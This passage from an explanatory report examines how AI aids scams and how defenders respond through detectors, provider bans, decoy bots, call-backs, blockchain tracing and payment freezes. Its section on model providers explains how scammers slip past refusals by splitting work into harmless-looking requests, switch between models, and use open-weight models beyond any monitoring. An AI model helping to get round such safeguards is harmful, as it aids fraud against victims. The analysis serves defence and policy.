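|---|---|---|---|
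| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Whenever a filter flagged a romance-baiting dialogue, it did so for the wrong reason. One classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The OpenAI and Google tools screen mainly for abusive language, so their failure to detect fraud isn't surprising. Llama Guard 3 covers some crimes, and it did well on tax scams, which threaten the victim and demand urgent action.

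A model wrote all the dialogues, though three experts checked 40% of the romance-baiting set. Those dialogues covered only contact and trust-building, so they contained no demand for money. Even a good filter would find little evidence of fraud in real chats at the same stages if it read one message at a time. The evidence is in the sequence of messages, as a stranger becomes close, moves the chat to another app and mentions an investment.

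Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that follows this sequence. It keeps a running summary of the chat, checks any links, phone numbers and company names against outside sources, and reassesses the conversation every few messages, more often as the chat looks more suspicious. They tested it on a set of 128 scam and 150 ordinary conversations, and on 83 conversations from real romance frauds.

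| Method | Scams caught, mixed set | False alarms, mixed set | Romance frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages only | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Last six messages | 60.9% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Whole transcript at once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| Running summary | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

The detector typically raised its first alarm at the sixth message of a romance fraud, which would be early enough to protect almost anyone, as half of those chats ran to 469 messages or more. However, the romance set contains no innocent chats, so a program that flagged everything would also score 100%.

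False alarms are the main problem. Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 innocent conversations that began the way scams do, with a wrong number, a recruiter or a relative asking for money, and the detector flagged 6.6% of them. At these rates, if 1% of someone's chats with strangers were scams and the rest were innocent chats of this kind, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. If 10% were scams, about 62% of the alarms would be genuine. The detector is therefore most useful once something has already made the user suspicious.

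Other tests suggest that recognising a scam is easier than judging how far it has gone. For *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 11,573 conversations from reports that the public had filed with an American consumer organisation. General-purpose models without extra training were much worse than specially trained ones at predicting when a scammer was about to demand money or information. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), which studied customer-service chats, also found that prompting a language model was not enough, while a specially adapted system usually identified the type of scam within one or two messages of the first evidence.

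Generative AI hides less evidence of a scam in a whole conversation than in a single message, because the scammer must eventually steer the victim towards a payment. The detector caught all 18 conversations in the mixed set that a model had written to simulate AI-assisted scams. It missed a romance-baiting chat that had not yet reached an investment, payment or link. Scammers could exploit this by waiting longer, which takes little effort when a machine writes the messages.

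The detector also needs access to the chat. Because scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps, the software would have to run on the victim's device or rely on the victim to copy in the text. Adnan and colleagues chose open-weight models that people can run privately, but both versions they tested are far too large for a phone. Smaller models might work, but the weaker of the two took about 15 messages on average to detect a romance fraud, while the stronger took nine.

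### What model providers do

Companies that run the most capable models can try to stop scammers from using them. They train models to refuse harmful requests, scan conversations with automatic classifiers, and ban accounts when staff confirm abuse. Anthropic (2025) described checking both what users write and what Claude replies, and summarising large numbers of conversations to find patterns that a single conversation would not reveal. Google says its defences for Gemini include classifiers, protections built into the model, and closing malicious accounts.

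Refusals are weak against romance baiting for the same reason that message filters are. A request to translate a compliment or make a reply warmer is usually harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty outside fraud, in which a Russian buyer used Claude to disguise purchases for military customers. Each quote request or supplier search looked ordinary, and Anthropic could see the purpose only by looking at the account's activity as a whole.

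Provider investigations find scams. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's cases included a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts whose operators posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Google (2026) reports that it saw highly realistic phishing made with AI and disabled the accounts involved.

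OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, which could see part of the scam that OpenAI could not. The operators combined romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation, so a filter for one type of scam would have missed much of their activity. Their messages suggested that they had reached hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm the losses, and its figures don't show how much money the bans saved.

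The bans are few compared with the size of the industry. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks of all kinds since February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Southeast Asia alone, and the insiders they asked used ChatGPT daily. A banned operator can open another account, and because workers mostly copy and paste, losing one account interrupts the work only briefly.

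OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that scammers may use different models at different points in an operation. WPTV describes an earlier case in which Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that would eventually run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could ban the accounts but had no control over the finished system.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider can scan the chats or close the account, and the user can change the model's instructions or retrain it. The German phishing study used self-hosted models of this kind to personalise its emails cheaply. Provider controls can keep scammers away from the strongest models, but a weaker model is good enough for a week of romantic small talk.

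### Bots that answer scammers

Defenders can also automate conversation. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that used language models to pose as potential victims and write to real scammers for five months. It started more than 2,600 conversations, which produced over 18,700 messages. Only 48.7% of scammers answered the first message, but the system obtained sensitive financial details, such as the accounts meant to receive victims' money, at a rate of about 32%.

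The phone company O2 built a similar bot for calls, an AI grandmother named Daisy, based on recordings from the scam-baiter Jim Browning. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with people who engage fake tech support agents by hand. Most were open to using AI, and one dreamed of keeping 30 bots talking at all times. Others preferred to handle calls themselves because it gave them more control. Most counted wasting scammers' time as a possible sign of success but also wanted results that someone could act on.

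As scammers automate, the account details a decoy collects are likely to be worth more than the time it wastes. A decoy does little harm to a scammer who automates replies, and may cost the defender as much to run as it costs the scammer to answer. But an account still has to come from a real person or pass an identity check. As a hypothetical example, suppose replacing an account costs a gang $500, and 32% of decoy conversations reveal an account that a bank then closes. Each conversation would cost the gang an average of $160, even if its chat software were free. The benefit depends on banks closing accounts quickly.

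Scammers can respond by using AI to screen out decoys. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models this contest over repeated conversations. Scammers have a limited supply of accounts for receiving money and lose them as defenders discover them, while defenders have a limited supply of email identities and lose them as scammers recognise them. A defender's bot therefore has to convince scammers that it is a victim worth pursuing, which becomes harder as scam software improves.

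AI also helps potential victims directly. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. That comparison includes only the scams OpenAI recognises, and it doesn't measure harm. A single scam operator may reach hundreds of people, while someone checking a message usually protects one person.

### Warnings, call-backs and code words

Warnings can reduce losses without making people better at spotting fakes. In a study by Adnan and colleagues, 100 people judged 12 conversations without software. They correctly identified 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the innocent conversations. When asked what they would do if faced with pressure, secrecy or an urgent request for payment, 83 chose to pause and check through an official or known channel. The other 17 chose a riskier option but were about as good at judging conversations (62% correct,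 against 61%). Caution and skill at detection therefore seem to be separate, although the risky group was small and pressure is harder to resist in a real scam than in a questionnaire.

In a second study, 45 people used the detector. After a scam warning, they chose a safe action 86.7% of the time, and 66.7% of the time when they disagreed with the warning. They were responding to sample conversations, but the results are consistent with the earlier phone experiment, in which warned participants gave away less. Brief training did not improve people's ability to recognise synthetic speech, so training would probably help more if it taught people what to do when a request arrives.

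The most useful rule is to stop the conversation and call back on a number obtained independently, such as the one on a bank card. The caller's voice, face and knowledge then no longer matter, because the check depends on who answers the real number. A Coinbase customer who hung up on "Fred Wilson" and contacted the company through its own app would have reached its real staff. The finance worker who saw a deepfake executive on a video call could have rung the executive's usual number, which an AI impersonator can't answer.

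The victim has to supply the number for a call-back, because a number in the message leads back to the scammer. The number shown on an incoming call does not prove who is calling, as the participants who received cloned voices from trusted numbers found. Call-backs also fail if criminals have taken over the real person's phone or email account. Companies can make call-backs more reliable by answering quickly and by never asking customers to stay on the line.

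A family code word protects against a relative's cloned voice because a scammer can copy the voice from social media samples but won't find the word in them. The family has to agree on the word in advance, keep it out of messages and remember it in an emergency. If a frightened relative forgets it, the family can still call back.

Both methods need an existing relationship, so they work best against support impersonation, fake officials who claim to represent a real agency, and false relatives. They do little against romance baiting, because the invented lover has no earlier phone number and the fake platform has its own helpline. The victim has to consult someone outside the romance, and scammers anticipate this. The Cambodian network, for example, told targets to keep their conversations secret. A request for secrecy is a better warning sign than anything in the lover's voice, face or writing,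 because it remains however convincing the AI impersonation is.

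## Defences that act on payments and suppliers

Even a victim who believes every message and keeps the romance secret has to send the money somewhere. The scammer has to provide a working wallet address or bank account, collect the payment and convert it into something they can spend. A language model can write the payment request, but better writing doesn't change the record of where the money went. AI should therefore weaken defences that act on that record less than it weakens defences that examine the message.

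### From one payment to a freeze

In November 2023 Tether, the company behind the dollar stablecoin USDT, told the US Secret Service about suspicious accounts that it and the exchange OKX had identified. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) describes the resulting case in detail and asks a court to order the forfeiture of about $225 million in USDT. These are prosecutors' allegations in a civil case, but they show how tracing works.

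One of the victims was the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, who embezzled about $47.1 million to invest in what turned out to be a romance-baiting platform. On 28 June 2023 he sent 3,116,350 USDT from his account at Kraken, an American exchange, to an address the scammers controlled. Investigators connected that payment through 17 transactions to an OKX account that received 11 deposits on 14 August. They worked backwards from OKX and got his name from Kraken's records.

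The 11 deposits came to only 197,597 USDT, about 6% of what he had sent. Launderers often use a peel chain, in which each transfer sends a small amount to one address and the rest to the next. Other people's money gets mixed in, so investigators need a rule to decide whose money moved. In this case they used "last in, first out". If an address receives $1,000 from a victim, then $1,000 from a stranger, and then sends out $1,000, this rule treats the outgoing money as the stranger's. "First in, first out" would treat it as the victim's. Because the coins are interchangeable, the rule is an accounting convention and can't prove which dollar went where.

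Investigators then looked for other people who had paid the same addresses. They found 93 addresses that the scammers had given to victims, and about 434 people who had sent money to them in some 1,200 payments. One address had received nearly $3.6 million, and investigators could identify 39 of its payers, including a man in Iowa who reported losing $11,000 and a man in Virginia who lost $548,000. Agents reached 60 of the 434 people, and all but one said they had been scammed. Prosecutors put the losses at about $19 million, but in one place they attribute that sum to all 434 people and in another to the 60 alone. The 93 addresses received more than $62 million, so most of the money probably came from victims nobody had identified.

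Public blockchain records don't connect deposits at an exchange to withdrawals, because the exchange pools its customers' coins and pays withdrawals from the pool. Only the exchange's own records do. OKX's records covered 144 accounts, 22 of which had received money from known victims. All 144 customers had Vietnamese identity documents, but nearly all logged in from the Philippines, and their email addresses followed the same pattern. Each of 132 accounts had shared an internet address with at least two others. Several customers had posed for their identity photos in the same room, in front of the same painting.

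The accounts took in about $3 billion in 263,000 deposits, some of it the same money deposited more than once. The coins then passed through 35 more addresses to seven final ones, which received about $513 million and still held $225 million when they were frozen. A judge approved a seizure warrant in May 2025. Because USDT has an issuer, the issuer could then destroy the frozen tokens and reissue them to the government, and it did.

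Investigators could trace only a tiny part of the money they froze to identified victims. In one deposit of about 4.5 million USDT, they could trace only 4,466 USDT to a particular victim. US law also allows the government to forfeit property involved in money laundering, so prosecutors can claim the whole sum without matching every coin to a person. Tracing, freezing and forfeiting the money did not depend on what the scammers had written or how they had looked on camera.

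### How reliable the labels are

Tracing shows that coins moved between addresses, but not who controls those addresses. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes how Chainalysis's Reactor software works this out. The software's best-known rule is that addresses which jointly fund one bitcoin transaction probably have the same owner, because spending from each address requires its private key. The software also groups addresses by patterns of behaviour, and it attaches names using court documents, leaked data and information from exchanges.

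The joint-funding rule can fail because some privacy tools are designed to combine strangers' coins in a single transaction. It also doesn't help with ordinary USDT transfers on Ethereum, which come from one address at a time. That is one reason the OKX case relied so heavily on shared logins and photographs.

Courts have accepted these methods without a full error rate. In the 2024 trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted of running the bitcoin-mixing service Bitcoin Fog, the government's experts used Chainalysis's Reactor software to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. The judge admitted the evidence although Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate. In one check, a cooperating defendant reviewed a set of addresses the software had grouped and found it was right 99.9146% of the time. The check did not measure how many addresses the software had missed.

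The missed addresses appear to be the larger problem. *Ghost Clusters*, by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three criminal services whose servers police had seized. Moen (2025), in *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study*, repeats the company's summary that it correctly identified up to 94.85% of addresses with minimal false positives. Marrinan reported figures of 25%, 79% and 95% for three criminal services. These appear to come from the same study, which would make the company's figure the best of three very different results.

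Independent tests of this kind are still rare. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) note in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* that researchers have seldom checked even the joint-funding rule against reliable data, although police use the rule widely.

A missed address loses a lead, but a wrongly labelled one could result in an innocent person's savings being frozen. A label is therefore a good reason to ask an exchange for its records, but weak grounds for taking someone's money without those records.

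### Calling people who are still paying

Tracing can also find victims before they have lost everything. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI and the Secret Service look for people who are currently paying into crypto investment scams. An FBI official explains in *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) that agents trace where the proceeds of fraud go, work backwards to the senders and phone them. Of the 3,780 people notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed, according to the FBI. Agents referred 38 of them for suicide intervention.

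The published totals have grown steadily. In the table below, the February 2025 figures come from Ward, the June figures from Orrick (2025), the end-of-2025 figures from the FBI's annual report, and the April 2026 figures from the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Date | People notified | Estimated savings | Average per person |
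|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4,300 | $285 million | $66,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | $401 million | $62,000 |
| End of 2025 | 8,000 | $500 million | $62,500 |
| April 2026 | 9,000 | $562 million | $62,000 |

In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) quoted the FBI's director as saying that agents had warned over 11,000 people and prevented more than $690 million in losses. He credited a broader programme, Operation Blackout, but the average loss prevented per person is again about $63,000, so these may be the same calls under a new programme name.

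The FBI does not explain how it estimates savings. Its examples include a man who was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account and a woman who was going to sell her house to invest $500,000. These examples suggest that agents count what people say they were planning to send. Some of those people would have become suspicious, run out of money or listened to a relative before paying, so the estimate is probably too high. If a third of the $226 million estimated for 2025 would have been saved anyway, the figure would fall to about $151 million.

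A warning doesn't always work either. In the OKX case, a Secret Service agent told a man in California on 28 February 2024 that the platform he was using was a scam and that he should stop paying. He had not yet tried to withdraw any money. By the time agents visited him on 5 March, he had tried to and had paid $50,000 in "withdrawal taxes".

The FBI could better estimate how much money its calls stop victims from sending to scammers, without withholding help from anyone. Agents can't call everybody on the same day, so they could call newly identified victims in random order and use the blockchain to compare payments by those already called with payments by those still waiting.

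Even on the FBI's figures, the programme is small. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, against 61,559 complaints about crypto investment fraud that year, and saved $226 million, against $7.2 billion in losses.

The calls also resemble the scams they are meant to stop, because a stranger claims to be from the FBI and brings alarming news about the victim's money. The FBI has warned that scammers impersonate its complaint centre, and a voice model could make such calls in large numbers. Agents promise not to ask for money or personal information and offer a way to verify who they are, but it is still safest if the victim looks up the FBI's number and calls back.

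### Recalling transfers and freezing coins

If victims pay by bank transfer, a bank may still be able to stop the money. The FBI's recovery team contacts the receiving bank, asks it to freeze the funds, and follows the money to a second account if necessary. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

That rate is a share of money and covers only the cases in which the team acted, about one in 260 complaints. The average case involved nearly $300,000. The process works best when a victim reports quickly and can supply bank details, so a person who discovers the fraud after three months would have much worse odds. The amount frozen was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

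The method also suits some scams better than others. Crypto accounts for 84% of losses to investment fraud but only 3% of losses to business email compromise, the fake-executive fraud that used to make up most of the team's cases. Among victims aged 60 or over, the team acted in 360 cases of tech support fraud or account takeover but only 64 cases of investment fraud. A recall can still help an investment victim who wires dollars to the scammers, or whose money hasn't yet been converted to crypto.

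Banks can link victims through a shared account, much as investigators link them through a shared crypto address. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had it frozen. The account's owner was also being scammed and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

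Crypto can be frozen only if it is found while an issuer or exchange still controls it. In February 2025 the FBI official quoted by Ward called the sums frozen and seized "very, very small" beside the losses. The sums have since grown. The Scam Center Strike Force, an American task force that targets the compounds, had seized over $401 million in crypto by November 2025, according to Burns Koven. The IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency* (2026) put freezes and seizures above $580 million by February, and the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* gives a later figure of more than $700 million.

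These totals count money the government has restrained. Victims must prove a claim to get any of it back, which may take years. The FBI's director says Operation Blackout has seized nearly $17 billion. If that includes the more than $15 billion that prosecutors moved to seize in October 2025 from one alleged Cambodian scam network, that case accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total.

Voluntary action by companies has produced much smaller sums. The Hacker News (2026) reported that during a "Disruption Week" in May 2026, firms froze over $3.8 million in crypto and helped take down millions of accounts that scammers used. Taking down the accounts was probably the more important result, but scammers can replace them cheaply.

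### Kiosks, delays and refunds

Other defences try to slow payments before they are sent. Crypto kiosks, which look like cash machines and convert cash into cryptocurrency, are an obvious place to do this. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving them in 2025, with losses of $389 million, 58% more than in 2024. People aged 60 or over reported about two-thirds of the losses, an average of $41,600 each. Burns Koven recommends that states require kiosk operators to limit transactions, warn customers, give receipts and refund some victims.

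California limits crypto kiosk customers to $1,000 a day with any one operator. At that rate, losing $41,600 would take 42 days, which gives the victim and their relatives time to notice. Scammers can get around the limit by sending the victim to several operators, or to a bank and an exchange. The FBI breaks kiosk losses down by age but not by state, so its figures can't be used to tell whether limits have reduced them. Kiosks also account for only about 3% of reported crypto losses, so even a limit that worked perfectly would not prevent most of those losses.

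Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. British banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Australia passed a law in 2025 that requires banks, phone companies and online platforms to take reasonable steps against scams. A firm that fails in its duties may have to compensate victims, but refunds aren't automatic.

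The British rule gives both banks a reason to look for scams, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Its main weakness is that it covers only transfers to someone else's account. It does not cover a romance-baiting victim who moves pounds to an exchange account in their own name and then sends coins to a scammer. Refunds also move the loss from customers to banks, and may not reduce what scammers take.

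A payment delay will work better against support impersonation than against romance baiting. Support impersonation depends on panic, and a customer who has to wait a day has time to call the real company. A romance-baiting victim has trusted the scammer for weeks and will probably wait out the delay. Burns Koven told senators that crypto customers who receive a scam warning send the money anyway more often than not.

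She also said that crypto businesses and banks lack a legal basis for holding such payments. She suggests letting them and stablecoin issuers choose to hold these payments, with protection from liability. Chainalysis, her employer, sells software that would be used to decide which payments to hold. The company credits this software with preventing more than $300 million in losses over 12 months but does not explain how it made the estimate.

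Holding suspicious payments also affects honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 first-time payments to crypto exchanges, of which 50 are for scams, and its software flags 80% of the scams and 2% of the rest. It would hold 40 scam payments and 199 honest ones. Refusing all 239 would be hard to defend. Holding them for a day and phoning each customer would be less disruptive, although the delay could cause losses for people trading a volatile coin.

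### Marketplaces and toolmakers

Scammers buy much of what they need, so police can also target the sellers. Many sellers advertise on guarantee services, marketplaces that hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Huione Guarantee was one of the largest. In 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime unit cut its parent company off from the American financial system, and Telegram removed some of its accounts. Burns Koven says these actions effectively shut the marketplace down, but its vendors moved to other platforms and carried on largely uninterrupted.

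The vendors could move easily because they already advertised in several places and had built reputations through customer reviews. Closing a marketplace removes its escrow service and perhaps some trust, but the launderers, software and customers remain. The British and American sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, targeted alleged scam operators rather than their suppliers. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with overseeing forced-labour scam compounds. The charges are unproven, but seizing $15 billion removes capital that can't be replaced by opening a new Telegram channel.

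In November 2025, Google sued the unnamed operators of Lighthouse, the phishing-kit vendor behind many of the toll texts. Going after a kit's developers makes more sense than removing the websites it produces. EconoTimes' *Brooklyn Prosecutors and FBI Disrupt 241 Crypto Scam Domains* (2026) describes a three-year investigation that took down 241 domains. At their peak, Lighthouse's customers created that many sites in about 35 minutes. The Brooklyn prosecutors recovered about $300,000 out of losses in the tens of millions.

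Investigators can trace some sellers of AI tools in the same way, because each crypto payment to a vendor's wallet points to a customer. Chainalysis found that 76% of the scams with such payments had both high revenue and many transfers. This makes a vendor's wallet useful for finding large scams, though it doesn't show that the tools made them large. Chainalysis also followed a ransom for a worker held in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

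Tracing cryptocurrency payments misses anyone who pays for AI by card, uses a free chatbot account or downloads an open-weight model. These are also the cheapest ways to write messages, so tracing is more useful against sellers of live video fakes, which are harder to build, than against suppliers of text. A seller may also have lawful customers, so a payment alone is weak evidence of fraud.

### When the conversation costs almost nothing

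Payment defences save victims money whether people or software write the messages, but they deter scammers less when conversations cost little to run. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 conversations bring in 20 payments averaging $2,764, or $55,280. Blocking 28% of that money wipes out the profit if people hold the conversations for $40,000, but defenders have to block about 98% if software does it for $1,000. Higher laundering fees, or a bank that stops a third of the payments, might therefore drive a scammer who relies on people out of business, while one who uses software would carry on with a smaller profit.

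Small losses are harder to police. At $62,000 saved per person, a call from an FBI agent is cheap. If software made it worthwhile for scammers to take $500 from each of 3,780 people, calling them all could save about $2 million, and the FBI would probably use its agents elsewhere. Burns Koven points out that police may give a small complaint low priority when they lack the tools to connect it to a larger scam. An AI-enabled scammer could exploit this by keeping each theft small and giving each victim a separate address, which costs nothing to create.

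Scammers still have to pool the money before they can spend it in bulk, which gives investigators another chance to trace it. One analyst with the right software can follow hundreds of small payments to the same exchange account and find victims who never reported the fraud. Chainalysis's Operation Spincaster used this approach in six countries and passed on more than 7,000 leads linked to about $187 million in losses. Exchanges and police used the leads to close accounts and seize funds.

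Faster laundering would make stolen funds harder to trace. In the OKX case, launderers often moved coins again within minutes, and the number of intermediate addresses ranged from eight to nearly 100. Each transfer cost $1 to $5, so the 25,000 transfers between the OKX accounts and the final addresses cost at most $125,000 to move $513 million. More than a dozen Secret Service staff needed a week of concentrated work to trace a large part of the network.

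Language models add little to launderers' speed, since simple scripts could already forward coins immediately, but they may help investigators more. *ABF-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on blockchain tracing when launderers split payments, route them through exchanges and services that swap coins between blockchains, and plant look-alike addresses to mislead investigators. Its checker marks each claimed transfer as valid, invalid or undetermined, so that a missing record doesn't count as evidence either way. A tracing agent that police use to request a freeze would also need to treat missing records as inconclusive.

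Launderers can also swap stablecoins for bitcoin, which nobody can freeze remotely, so police have to find the keys. British police did so in the case of Zhimin Qian, whose investment fraud in China cheated more than 128,000 people between 2014 and 2017. They recovered over 61,000 bitcoin, and a British court jailed her in November 2025, eight years after the fraud ended. For most victims, the payment is easiest to stop while the money is still in a bank or an exchange, before the first transfer to the scammer's address.
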